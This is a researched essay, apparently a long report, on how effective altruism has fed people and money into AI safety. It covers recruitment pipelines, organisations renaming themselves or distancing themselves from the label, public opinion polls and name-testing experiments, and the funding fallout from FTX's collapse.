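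ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, asks for applicants who have taken a first step into the field. The examples it gave in 2026 included a BlueDot course, a university course and events with a local university group. A person can now take these steps without hearing about global poverty work. But ML4Good posted its call for applicants on the EA Forum, which suggests that some people who take this path still start in effective altruism.

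### What newcomers meet in 2026

The old path also still exists. In April 2026, *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania student publication 34th Street Magazine, described the revival of the university's effective altruism club. When Hazem Hassan, now the club's president, arrived on campus, it had no active members. Its earlier organisers had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". A group can succeed at sending its best organisers into AI safety and have nobody left to recruit their successors.

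Hassan, the club's president, opened the first general meeting with a comparison that effective altruists have used for years. Training a guide dog for one blind American cost about $40,000 in 2013, and the same money could have paid for surgery to save 2,000 people from blindness caused by trachoma. Hassan had found effective altruism at school and planned to become an entrepreneur, donate the income and perhaps enter politics. But reading the movement's forums while rebuilding the club gave Hassan a sense of dread about AI, and Hassan was now considering a career in AI safety.

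The broad route seems to have worked as its supporters describe, although an engineering student in 2026 had plenty of other chances to hear about AI risk. Hassan's reasoning from school applies here. Hassan ran a service that helped students get into college, but gave it up because places were limited, so it did good only if its clients were better than the people they replaced.

Another Penn student, Evan Osgood, came to AI safety more directly. The summer before the last year of high school, Osgood attended the Atlas Fellowship, a programme in Berkeley that came with a scholarship of up to $50,000. In 2022 it chose 100 teenagers from more than 4,000 applicants. A class taught by alignment researchers convinced Osgood that the problem was serious, and Osgood now does AI safety research at Penn. Osgood doesn't seem to have needed an argument about aid charities, but Open Philanthropy and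 the FTX Future Fund had paid for the programme, partly to introduce teenagers to effective altruism and related ideas.

The magazine also found people who left or limited their involvement. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto's group, found the ideas interesting but quit because she disliked "how instrumental I felt". A former Atlas fellow, whom the magazine calls Alice, limited her contact with the movement after several men there, including an instructor, pressed her to defend her feminism. Programme records rarely include such people. Two cases in a critical magazine feature can't show how common such experiences are, but Alice's shows that a direct programme can also put people off, particularly when the same community runs it.

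### Whose people and money built the direct route

Direct recruitment grew out of effective altruism. The organiser who preferred AI safety groups had learned to organise in effective altruism and existential-risk groups at Stanford, and wrote that effective altruists did much of the field-building and wrote much of the reading material. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-generated reference site, MATS began in 2021 under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which that organiser had run, and became independent by summer 2023. Without those student groups, someone else would have had to start such programmes in a field that was still small.

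Much of BlueDot's money has the same origin. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists a grant to BlueDot of $25.6 million over three years, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. That is over a third of the $71 million BlueDot says it has raised, and Open Philanthropy had supported BlueDot before. The older AI institutes could not have paid for anything similar on their 2015 budgets.

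I therefore think effective altruism deserves much of the credit for the early success of direct recruitment, mainly because of its organisers and its largest funder. It is much less clear that introducing students to poverty first contributed. A funder can pay for an AI course that doesn't cover global poverty, though this one grew out of GiveWell and might not have existed without the interest in aid charities.

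AI safety training programmes probably no longer need effective altruism groups to fill their places. MATS turns away most of its applicants, and AI safety groups were already attracting more of the technically strong students in 2023. If every general effective altruism group closed, the programmes would probably lose some unusually committed people and some who are better suited to policy or ethics than to machine learning, but losing Coefficient Giving's money would harm them far more.

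## How AI safety organisations have used and shed the effective altruism label

People who run AI safety organisations can learn things that surveys miss, such as why a strong candidate turned down a job or why an official stopped answering emails. They can then decide whether to keep using the effective altruism name. These decisions suggest whether leaders thought the name helped their organisations, but the leaders may have been wrong, and the decisions don't show how many recruits the name gained or lost. Several of the best-known changes also had little to do with reputation, according to the people who made them.

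### A team drops two labels

Claire Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the movement's outreach, was once formally called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". In March 2022, *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (Zabel, 2022) discussed possible grants for outreach about AI safety and for spreading effective altruism beyond its existing hubs. By October 2023 the team was called "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", and its division had been renamed from "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks". By Open Philanthropy's later count, the programme has made over 1,270 grants worth more than $440 million, so many groups had reason to notice its name.

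When a reader of the EA Forum asked why Open Philanthropy had dropped "longtermism" from the division's name, staff replied that people don't need a longtermist philosophy to work on risks from AI or biology. They had picked the new name from a few candidates after a survey, and it didn't imply a change of strategy. It was also the division's original name, in use as early as 2015. Barnes saw the same shift at Giving What We Can, which was naming a new fund the year the division was renamed.

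The reply covers "longtermism" but not "effective altruism", which the reader hadn't asked about. Zabel's memo on recruitment is the best guide to the "effective altruism" label. Zabel complained that colleagues used "increasingly awkward and convoluted rhetorical maneuvers" to apply the words "EAs" or "longtermists" to anyone who shared their goals. Zabel also thought the movement had become too broad for its members to get along easily. For example, people working on US government policy need to look respectable, while a researcher on wild animal suffering wants to talk freely about whether insects feel pain.

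The memo came out in June 2023, but Zabel wrote it in July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed. It was not an official position. Still, Zabel headed the team and already wanted less emphasis on effective altruism, so the collapse can't fully explain the new name.

Open Philanthropy's hiring round in late 2023 gives some idea of whom it hoped to reach. Open Philanthropy (2023) said its catastrophic-risk teams were turning down promising grants for lack of staff. The ideal candidates in its job adverts included a Washington policy veteran with little professional experience of AI, and a hardware engineer at a chip company who had recently become interested in reducing AI risk. Neither would necessarily call themselves a longtermist. But the adverts still reflected the movement's habits of thought, even without its name. Open Philanthropy wanted grantmakers who were comfortable thinking in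 terms of expected value, and a person in charge of policy advocacy who would get the most impact from every dollar.

Organisations working on AI and other catastrophic risks were also still drawing staff from global health. Open Philanthropy had just set up a team to compare catastrophic risks, and most of its members had been working on global health and wellbeing less than a year before. The team was small and did research for grantmakers, not technical safety work, but it is a rare documented case of people moving straight from poverty-related work to work on AI and other catastrophic risks.

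Good candidates were hard to find. Partway through the round, the technical AI safety team had 53 applicants. Eli Rose, who had taken part in earlier rounds for Zabel's team, said that without the top one to three candidates, the team often wouldn't have hired anyone. With so few strong candidates, a name that puts off two or three of them can prevent a hire. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a comparison of applicants before and after the change, and ChatGPT's release in between would have made one hard to interpret.

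Open Philanthropy, the funder, also treated the question as open. The same programme made an $88,240 grant, *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*, for experiments on how the public responds to different ways of branding effective altruism and longtermism.

### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

In November 2025 the whole of Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. The old name did not mention effective altruism, and the stated reasons for changing it were practical. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the communications director explained that outsiders treated Open Philanthropy as another name for Good Ventures, although it now worked with many donors. "Open" had also referred partly to the organisation's unusual transparency. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation it had with an expert, but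 it had grown too large to continue.

Staff of Coefficient Giving also wrote on the EA Forum that some journalists had mistaken them for part of OpenAI, and some grant applicants had mistaken them for the Open Society Foundations. Money was probably the main reason for the name change. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote for Coefficient Giving (2025) that donors other than Good Ventures had given over $100 million through the organisation in 2024 and more than twice that so far in 2025.

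In the forum post, the funder answered "Nope" to the question of whether its relationship with effective altruism would change, and promised to keep supporting groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism. But the main text of the two announcements on its own website doesn't mention the movement. Both describe its method of choosing causes, which is to look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable. The funder therefore acknowledges effective altruism when writing for people in the movement, but not when introducing itself to everyone else. It may be cautious about the name, or it may think a new donor doesn't need to know it.

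Berger presented AI and global health together. His list of achievements includes health grants that have saved over 100,000 lives and, a few lines later, the organisation's early grants to AI safety researchers. A wealthy donor who reads it will encounter both causes together, much as a newcomer to effective altruism did ten years ago.

According to the wiki article *Coefficient Giving*, Moskovitz and Tuna took inspiration from *The Life You Can Save*, Peter Singer's book on global poverty, before they started Good Ventures. Their foundation and Coefficient Giving have also contributed to the running costs of GiveWell (2017), up to a cap of 20%. If Singer's argument for helping the poor brought the couple into the movement, it may have mattered more to AI safety than student recruitment, since they became the field's largest donors. But they might have found another way to AI, as plenty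 of people in their industry did.

### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would put its new effort into helping the world through the arrival of AGI. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but said it was making the change because AGI by 2030 now looked plausible and governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms that would govern it. It also lacked the researchers to cover AI properly alongside everything else.

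It kept its old articles online but mostly stopped writing new ones on subjects unrelated to AI. Its job board would still list jobs outside AI, but with a higher bar for including them. It would do less to build the effective altruism community and "little to no" research on careers in other causes. Staff admitted that this was a bet and that those causes would suffer from neglect. They suggested that other groups fill the gap, and named the Centre for Effective Altruism as one that was still building the wider movement.

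They didn't give reputation as a reason. They wrote that the principles of effective altruism had deeply informed their values and that those values hadn't changed. They thought the principles were especially useful to people inside AI companies, who can do a great deal of harm by accident. They also went ahead with a general career guide as a book, partly to reach more people and get them thinking about impact. Koehler's memo shows that the web team intended to keep introducing readers to the movement.

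So the decision is poor evidence that the label was doing harm. It is better evidence about broad outreach, because the staff had more than ten years of records on how people change careers. But shorter forecasts alone could explain the decision, even if broad outreach was working as well as ever. If a student takes three years to move from malaria nets to AI safety, one who started in 2025 would arrive in 2028, with perhaps two years left before AGI.

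The change addresses part of the bait-and-switch complaint. Binksmith, who replied to readers for 80,000 Hours, hoped that an explicit focus on AGI would make the organisation's views on the most pressing problems more transparent. A visitor who wants to work on malaria can now tell fairly quickly that most of the help isn't meant for them. Another reader wondered what would happen to people who usually come into effective altruism through easier causes such as global health. Some of them may now find the movement later or never find it.

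### The Centre for Effective Altruism keeps several causes

The Centre for Effective Altruism could hardly drop the label, which is in its name. It could have followed 80,000 Hours and turned its conferences and groups over to AI, but it has not done so. In the 2026 interview that eNCA published, Zachary Robinson, the Centre's head, said that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis of any cause, but that it would be false to say effective altruism is AI safety. He also said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" that people sometimes honestly misunderstand them. He saw that year's hostile attention as a reason to explain more, since people had become curious.

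He thought the movement was recovering from its bad years after FTX, and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended, recalled finding it slightly off-putting when AI became a major cause. He later decided he had been totally wrong, and now thinks nobody would take AI risk seriously without the movement's early work. His case is a good example of how a broad movement can win someone over slowly, but a reporter at the conference would not have met people who had the same first reaction and left the movement.

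### Anthropic's early ties

Anthropic has moved furthest from the label in public, and it had a lot to move away from. burner2 (2025), in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, collected the links in a post on the EA Forum that March:

| Person | Role at Anthropic | Tie to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 43rd person to take Giving What We Can's pledge; advised Open Philanthropy |
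| Amanda Askell | Early employee | 67th person to take the pledge |
| Holden Karnofsky | Joined in January 2025 | Co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy |
| Zachary Robinson | Trustee | Heads the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Trustee | Former managing director of GiveWell |
| Kanika Bahl | Trustee | Heads Evidence Action, a health charity that GiveWell has long funded |
| Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried | Early investors | Three of the movement's largest donors |

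As of March 2025, three trustees ran the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can in theory exercise significant control over the company. Shah had left GiveWell to run the Clinton Health Access Initiative, so two of the three worked in global health. The poverty side of the movement had therefore supplied people whose job was to hold an AI company to its mission. These two came from the same small network as the company's founders, although a company can find experienced charity executives without a movement's help.

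The company also adopted some of the movement's norms. According to burner2, its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and it has hired someone to study the welfare of AI systems, a subject few people outside effective altruism discuss.

Yet Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who is Dario's sister and Karnofsky's wife, told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the label and that it seemed to her "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the same magazine that she had met effective altruists at work but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*), but he agrees with some of the ideas, according to 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese account of a *New York Times* profile.

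None of them seems to have explained the distance. burner2 guessed that the company had made a communications decision because the name has bad associations in some circles, and thought the evasiveness would make people trust it less. burner2 wrote that people don't have to adopt a label but could simply say that effective altruist principles motivate many of the staff.

An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist partly agreed. The employee found the *Wired* quotations misleading in isolation, but thought it very hard to look good when a journalist is searching old statements for hypocrisy. In the employee's view, Anthropic was far closer to the movement than almost any other large firm, but far less close than an effective altruist organisation. The employee thought the movement had probably helped Anthropic a good deal on balance, though some of the company's fiercest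 opponents are also effective altruists. Anthropic clearly benefited, the employee said, whenever effective altruism led someone to join who otherwise wouldn't have.

This is one person's impression, but it suggests that Anthropic gains recruits from a movement its leaders disclaim. It is unclear whether those recruits benefit AI safety, since Anthropic also builds AI.

### Who pays when people disown the movement

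Ben West, commenting on burner2's post, compared effective altruism to a commons from which organisations draw staff and money. He argued that if none of them admits it was useful, people will contribute too little to it in future. Lorenzo Buonanno answered that Anthropic has contributed plenty in return, through its safety research, its founders' pledges and the large paper profits of its early investors. West accepted much of this but still thought the company's messaging made the movement look less useful than it was.

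Marcus Abramovitch attributed the effective altruism name's loss of value partly to FTX and partly to how members reacted to it. In his account, people with good reputations stopped using the name after FTX in case something else went wrong. This was prudent for each of them, but it left the public with worse examples of effective altruists, which gave others more reason to stop using the name.

Disowning the movement may not work. A memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 named Dario Amodei as one of the people who built effective altruism, regardless of what he had told interviewers. The *New York Times* profile, as retold by 凤凰网, summed up his life so far in two terms, rationalism and effective altruism. Anyone can find the pledge list online, so a denial mostly gives reporters a claim to check.

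An essay on the EA Forum, written after 80,000 Hours changed its focus, complained that some former members had gone from not mentioning effective altruism to disparaging it. It argued that this was a mistake even for people who care only about AI, because outsiders will associate the movement with its concerns about AI anyway, so disparaging the movement also discredits those concerns. The essay also warned that people who adopt a neutral image to gain influence may slowly forget what they wanted the influence for. Koehler agreed that there were some worrying signs, but had also met people in AI safety who questioned whether the field's prevailing plans were best for the world.

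The usual reply is that labels get in the way of broad alliances, and the essay's author granted that they do. A senator who wants safety tests for AI models may not want to answer questions about shrimp welfare. A union or a church might support the same law but dislike what it has read about utilitarians. One commenter on *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* compared the problem to telling people you are a Christian when the only Christians they have heard of are Mormons, since a liberal Episcopalian might not have time to explain the difference. People who call themselves "EA-adjacent" may be in a similar position.

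Both sides can be right, because choosing a neutral name is different from denying a connection. Open Philanthropy's team can use the name "Global Catastrophic Risks" without hiding anything, since it describes what they work on. A senator can work with a team of that name without taking a view on its staff's philosophy. Calling effective altruism outdated doesn't help build alliances in the same way, and it annoys the people most likely to apply for a job.

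People disagreed about how much the name puts others off. One commenter on burner2's post thought that hardly anyone cares about effective altruism except its members and a few critics acting in bad faith, and guessed that at most a fifth of people in the technology industry recognise the name. Neel Nanda disagreed, saying that many people in Silicon Valley's AI circles think badly of it, though neither had figures to support their view.

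The decisions of several organisations to distance themselves from the label should not be counted as independent judgements. Coefficient Giving funds the Centre for Effective Altruism and is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, to which it had given over $20 million up to 2025, according to the wiki article *80,000 Hours*. Most of the money it distributes comes from Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, now works for Anthropic. These people know one another and read the same forum, so a belief that the name had become a liability could have spread among them without anyone testing it.

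A commenter quoted Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding page, which described them both as excited about effective altruism, and others thought this was unfair. In that discussion, West wrote that a "non-trivial number" of people he had wanted to hire for leadership positions in effective altruism had declined for reasons such as not wanting the EA Forum to pick over their private lives. Those jobs were in the movement itself, so some of the people who declined may still have gone to work on AI safety without the effective altruism label.

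## What polls and message experiments show about reputation

Pollsters have found that most outsiders have never heard of effective altruism. Leaders who dropped the label were acting on their own sense of what outsiders think of it.

### How many people know the term

In 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether they were familiar with effective altruism, and 22% said they were. Many were probably guessing, because "effective" and "altruism" are ordinary words and people don't like to seem ignorant.

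Rethink Priorities checks whether people who say they have heard of effective altruism know what it is. Its survey shows people a list of terms and asks which they have heard of. Eight percent of US adults say they have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers made up. The survey then asks those who pick effective altruism and claim at least a basic understanding of it to explain it in their own words. An explanation passes the looser of two tests if it alludes to some of the movement's core ideas. It passes the stricter test if it unmistakably mentions one of those ideas, such as doing the most good through charity or careers, or names someone connected with the movement, including people known for a scandal.

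| Rethink Priorities survey of US adults | Claim to know the term | Pass the looser test | Pass the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | 1% or less |

The decline may not be real, because the 2022 figures are likely too high. That year, about 10% of the people who passed the stricter test also claimed to know "gastronomic realism", an obscure philosophical term that only 3% of the whole sample claimed to know. Some of those who passed had probably looked up effective altruism before explaining it. Between 2024 and 2025, when the method stayed the same, awareness didn't reliably change.

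Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and effective altruism's best-known donor, is far better known than the movement. In 2025, 20% of US adults said they had heard of him, compared with 6% for GiveWell, 4% for Open Philanthropy and about 1% for 80,000 Hours. Respondents said they had heard of William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom about as often as they said so of a made-up name.

But AI safety recruits from only part of the population. Men were two to three times as likely as women to know of effective altruism, and awareness was also higher among people who were aged 25 to 45, had high incomes or had attended certain elite universities. Rethink Priorities' research suggests that average awareness at such universities could be over 10%. Even 1% of American adults is more than 2.5 million people, far more than the whole AI safety field employs. A large share of the field's potential recruits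 could know of effective altruism even though hardly anyone else does. However, these questions don't measure whether people connect the movement with AI safety, and someone who has heard of GiveWell might not.

### What people think of it

Most people who know of effective altruism like it. In the 2025 survey, 65–70% of those who passed either test felt positive about it, and 20–28% felt negative.

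These percentages come from very few people. In the 2024 survey, which Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* describes in full, nine respondents alluded to FTX when they explained effective altruism. All nine viewed the movement negatively. They were more than half of the respondents who knew the term and had a negative view, so that group had fewer than 18 people out of 4,890. A few more or fewer could have changed the result considerably.

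In 2025, people who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism about one point lower than people who hadn't. FTX may have caused the difference, but people who follow financial news may also be more sceptical of a movement popular with rich technologists.

Rethink Priorities also described effective altruism to people who had never heard of it. The description summed up the movement's approach and said it mostly supports charities working on "global poverty, factory farming, or risks to the long term future", with AI as an example of such risks. In 2025, 57% reacted positively, 36% were neutral and 7% reacted negatively.

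The survey respondents were in a position close to that of someone hearing about poverty and AI together for the first time, and few of them objected. But none of them read a description of AI safety alone, so the result can't show whether the poverty work made AI safety more or less appealing. In addition, a sympathetic organisation wrote the description, while a newcomer may hear about the movement from a critic.

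Reactions were slightly less positive than in 2024, mainly because more people were neutral. The decline was largest among Republicans, older people and people with less education. In 2025, 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans reacted positively.

Rethink Priorities planned to repeat its Pulse survey at least three times. It doesn't seem to have published results from 2026, so no comparable poll shows whether the political attacks on the movement that autumn changed opinion or only made more people aware of it.

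### Poverty and AI as causes

Americans rate global poverty as a more important cause than AI risk, but they are not especially enthusiastic about either. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked some respondents how important ten causes were and asked the rest whether they supported donations to them. Cancer research and mental health ranked highest on both questions. Global health and development ranked in the middle on importance, and AI risk ranked in the lower half. Rethink Priorities estimated that 69% of US adults would support donations to cancer research more strongly than donations to improve global health.

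The movement's usual first step may also be less inviting than its supporters think. Just over half of US adults had given to charity in the past year, but only 2% of donors said they had used a recognised charity evaluator. Most people disagreed that it was both possible and morally good for most Americans to give 10% of their income to people in poor countries. General goodwill toward charity doesn't extend very far to what GiveWell or Giving What We Can asks of people. Outreach based on malaria nets can still work, since a movement needs only a small minority to respond.

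Republicans and Democrats rate AI risk about equally, but Democrats rate global health noticeably higher than Republicans do and like the idea of effective altruism more. An AI safety group that needs votes from both parties could therefore make its cause more partisan by linking it to effective altruism.

The public doesn't seem to need an introduction through charity to take AI seriously. Of three views of AI development, people agreed most with the view that AI could pose a significant danger to humanity and needs research, oversight, regulation or even a pause. They tended to disagree with speeding up development. This somewhat supports Zabel's argument for a direct approach. However, 60% of people reported little daily worry about AI, and agreeing with a survey statement takes much less commitment than changing careers.

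### Opinion after FTX

Seven months after FTX collapsed, *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) reviewed the available surveys and concluded that feelings about effective altruism had not changed much overall. In surveys of the general public and of more educated, better-informed Americans, about 1% of people who knew of the movement mentioned FTX. Attitudes among people who knew of effective altruism may have improved. But those who also knew about FTX rated the movement about 1.5 standard deviations lower, a very large difference, although the estimate was highly uncertain.

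Of the 233 students in a survey between November 2022 and February 2023 who had encountered effective altruism, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. Organisers of university groups rated their worry about how their campus saw them at 3.8 out of 10 on average. Only two organisers brought up FTX, and both said it hadn't affected their group.

A reader pointed out that the student survey could miss distrust caused by FTX. The survey asked what effective altruism meant and where people had first heard of it. Someone who learned about the movement in a philosophy class and came to distrust it because of FTX could answer both questions without mentioning the scandal. The reader suggested asking whether people had any concerns or negative opinions about effective altruism.

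The movement's own members reacted much more strongly. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 of them, surveyed in December 2022. On average, their satisfaction with the community, rated out of 10, was about half a point lower than they remembered it being before FTX's collapse. Among 951 people who gave both ratings, 43% reported a fall and 4% a rise.

| Effect of FTX on members, December 2022 | Share who agreed |
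|---|---|
| Concerned about the movement's central organisations | 58% |
| Concerned about the community and its norms | 55% |
| Less likely to associate themselves publicly with effective altruism | 38% |
| Lost substantial trust in its leaders or public figures | 31% |
| Concerned about its principles or philosophy | 25% |

Members who gave more priority to global poverty and mental health expressed more concern on every relevant question Rethink Priorities asked, and were more inclined to avoid publicly associating with the movement. Those who gave more priority to AI and other longtermist causes were less concerned and less inclined to avoid it. FTX therefore seems to have done more to alienate people who might later have moved from poverty to AI than those who had already chosen AI.

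A year later, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, found that average satisfaction had fallen slightly further, from 6.99 to 6.77. Among their 398 respondents, 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, and 15% had temporarily stopped promoting effective altruism. Only 6% had stopped permanently, and 4% had stopped working on any of its projects.

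Most of the changes in behaviour were common only among dissatisfied members, but satisfied members had often stopped using the name too. Many people probably did so as a precaution of the kind Marcus Abramovitch described.

The worst of the decline seems to have passed. In the 2024 EA Survey, average satisfaction was 7.11, not significantly different from 7.26 in 2020. The Centre for Effective Altruism says that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in the first year of its 2025–26 strategy. It says it also held its largest conference yet that year, without lowering its admissions standard. The name can evidently still attract people, but satisfaction scores leave out anyone who left in disgust, and growth in the Centre's programmes doesn't show whether any machine-learning researchers joined.

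### The few people whose opinion matters most

The national average can stay the same while the movement's reputation gets much worse among people with influence over AI. Suppose the Americans who matter most to AI safety are 5,000 senior researchers, officials who write AI policy and journalists who cover it. Only about one in ten random polls of 5,600 adults would include any of them. If all 5,000 came to dislike effective altruism, the share of Americans who dislike it would rise by about 0.002 percentage points.

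Surveying these groups separately would be more useful than running bigger polls, which wouldn't help much. Rethink Priorities has said it would do this if somebody paid for it. Justen and colleagues' survey of AI safety experts came closest to this approach, but it asked insiders what they thought outsiders believed.

The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. The 2023 collection of surveys, *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, mentions claims that FTX had especially alarmed people who work in policy. Its compilers found this plausible, but one of them suspected that effective altruists in policy were overestimating how much outsiders cared. An organiser at Effective Altruism Netherlands reported that friendly organisations had explicitly refused to be publicly associated with the group because the name had become a serious drawback among their own important contacts,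 particularly in the United States. The organiser worried that the reassuring polls would lead people to conclude that the movement had no reputation problem.

One reader of the 2023 collection asked whether anyone had studied machine-learning researchers, leading academics or the San Francisco Bay Area's technology scene. The reader guessed that these people might think much worse of effective altruism than its members or the public did. One of the compilers knew of no plans for such a study but agreed it would be useful, especially for deciding how AI safety projects should present themselves to AI researchers.

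Those researchers might also think better of effective altruism than the reader expected. People close to the movement have more chances to hear about its scandals, but also to meet members they respect.

### Tests of names and descriptions

In 2024 Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies on the EA Forum. The studies measured, on a seven-point scale, how much members of the public liked various causes and labels.

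In the first study, about 1,400 US adults saw a randomly chosen description of each cause, either moderate or more controversial. For AI, the moderate version focused on making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the controversial one on the possible threat of human extinction. People generally liked the controversial versions less. The difference was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but absent for pandemics and climate change.

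The description of global health that the researchers labelled "controversial" was the movement's standard pitch, which is to help the world's poorest people through the interventions with the best evidence, such as malaria nets and cash transfers. The moderate version mentioned only better healthcare and economic conditions for the poor. The researchers judged the standard pitch more likely to put people off, although effective altruists consider it the easiest part of their message.

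In the second study, about 2,100 US adults saw either names, descriptions, or both. Most names did worse alone than with a description, mainly because more people gave neutral answers to terms they didn't understand. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well whether people saw the name, the description, or both, while "longtermism" did badly in all three cases.

The third study compared AI safety directly with the broader ideas. About 1,200 UK adults rated several names with descriptions, and the researchers estimated how often a person would rate AI safety above another item. In the table, 50% means no preference.

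| Item | Average rating out of 7 | Estimated share who would rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving and a little below AI safety. Respondents most wanted to learn more about global catastrophic risk reduction, followed closely by AI safety, with longtermism last.

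These results support Open Philanthropy's decision in 2023 to replace "Longtermism" with "Global Catastrophic Risks". They also suggest that AI safety doesn't need to rely on effective altruism's appeal, since it was already slightly more popular under its own name. They don't suggest that the British public dislikes effective altruism.

AI safety rated highly in the British study, while AI risk was in the lower half in the Pulse survey. Both results can be true because Pulse compared AI risk with causes such as cancer research, while the British study compared AI safety mostly with abstract ideas like longtermism.

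Rethink Priorities' researchers asked forecasters on Manifold, a prediction market, six questions about the results, and the forecasts were wrong on four. The forecasters expected people to like effective altruism more than global catastrophic risk reduction, and effective giving more than AI safety. The forecasts were never very confident, but the errors are a reason to be cautious about the instincts of leaders who keep or drop a label without testing it.

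Longtermism may win over more people when they hear the philosophical case for it, as in a seminar, than when they see only the word or a short description, as on a poster. *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports three pre-registered studies (studies planned in detail beforehand) in which presenting people with that case had both effects. The British respondents had read only a short description, which referred to a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away".

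In a later Rethink Priorities test of 1,006 US adults, people were considerably more interested in effective altruism when its tagline used the phrase "the most good" than when it used "do good better", which comes from the title of MacAskill's 2015 book. An unpopular slogan could therefore make the movement look less popular than it is.

All these experiments measured whether the general public liked something or wanted to know more, not whether anyone would enter AI safety. In the British study, each person also rated several items, which encouraged them to compare the names, whereas a student usually sees one poster. The researchers planned to show people a single realistic advert and measure their interest in joining a mailing list. They later said their next studies would probably compare messages about AI with messages about effective altruism in general, but they don't seem to have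 published the results.

### The missing experiment

In a more useful test, the organisers of a real AI safety fellowship would invite applications from people who could do the work, such as doctoral students in machine learning or policy staff with no ties to effective altruism. They would randomly send each person one of three truthful invitations. One would describe only the fellowship, another would add that effective altruists had helped to fund it, and the last would also mention the movement's work on malaria. The organisers would then count completed applications, assess the applicants' ability and check two years later who was working in the field.

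Comparing the first two groups would show how many people the label deters, and the third would show whether the poverty work reduces or increases this effect. If 4% of people normally applied and the label cut this to 3%, the experiment would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level.

That would be a large effect, a loss of a quarter of the applicants. In the earlier invented example comparing gains and losses, broad outreach broke even when the link deterred only 6% of potential recruits. Detecting a loss that small, from 4% to 3.76%, would take about 100,000 people per group, far more than a specialised fellowship could reasonably invite.

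Asking people whether they would consider applying would be cheaper. If half normally said yes, about 4,300 people per group would be enough to detect a 6% loss. But many people who say they would consider a fellowship never apply, and some who say no might change their minds after talking to a friend.

Organisers would also need to ask everyone, after they had responded, whether they already knew of the link with effective altruism. Someone who knew of it and disliked it might ignore any of the three invitations, so comparing the groups would not reveal the damage the movement's reputation had already done.

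## What scandals and political attacks did to AI safety

Four times since 2022, news coverage has linked effective altruism to AI safety much more prominently than usual. If the link drives people away, recruitment, funding or access to people in power should have fallen afterwards. But something else important was happening each time, which makes the effect of the coverage hard to isolate.

### The collapse of FTX

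Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw money it no longer had. A jury later convicted him of fraud. His connection to AI safety was public. In February 2022 his foundation had opened the FTX Future Fund, which listed AI first among its interests and hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. He had also put about $500 million of FTX's money into Anthropic.

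By September the fund had committed about $160 million across all its causes. Its staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that many of the promised grants would probably never be paid. Grantees who had hired people in expectation of the money now had to find it elsewhere. Grants that had already been paid might rightfully belong to FTX's customers, and the Alignment Research Center, a small safety institute, decided to return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed both the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, later agreed to pay almost $27 million to the bankruptcy estate.

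Open Philanthropy was the obvious alternative for grantees who had lost FTX funding, but it paused most new longtermist commitments that November and raised its standard for grants. It did so partly because it now faced requests that two large funders had shared, and partly because of the fall in the stock market. Moskovitz's fortune came largely from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, lost nearly two-thirds of its value during 2022. Open Philanthropy would probably have become stricter that winter even if FTX had survived.

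AI safety would hardly have had the lost grants without effective altruism, so their loss was not simply a harm caused by the association. MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn money in order to give it away. Without the movement, the Future Fund might never have existed. The real harm was the months that people wasted on plans they couldn't carry out, the legal bills, and the damage to the reputation of a field that had accepted a fraudster's money.

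Funding for AI safety recovered. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic kept the money FTX had invested, and in 2024 FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay customers.

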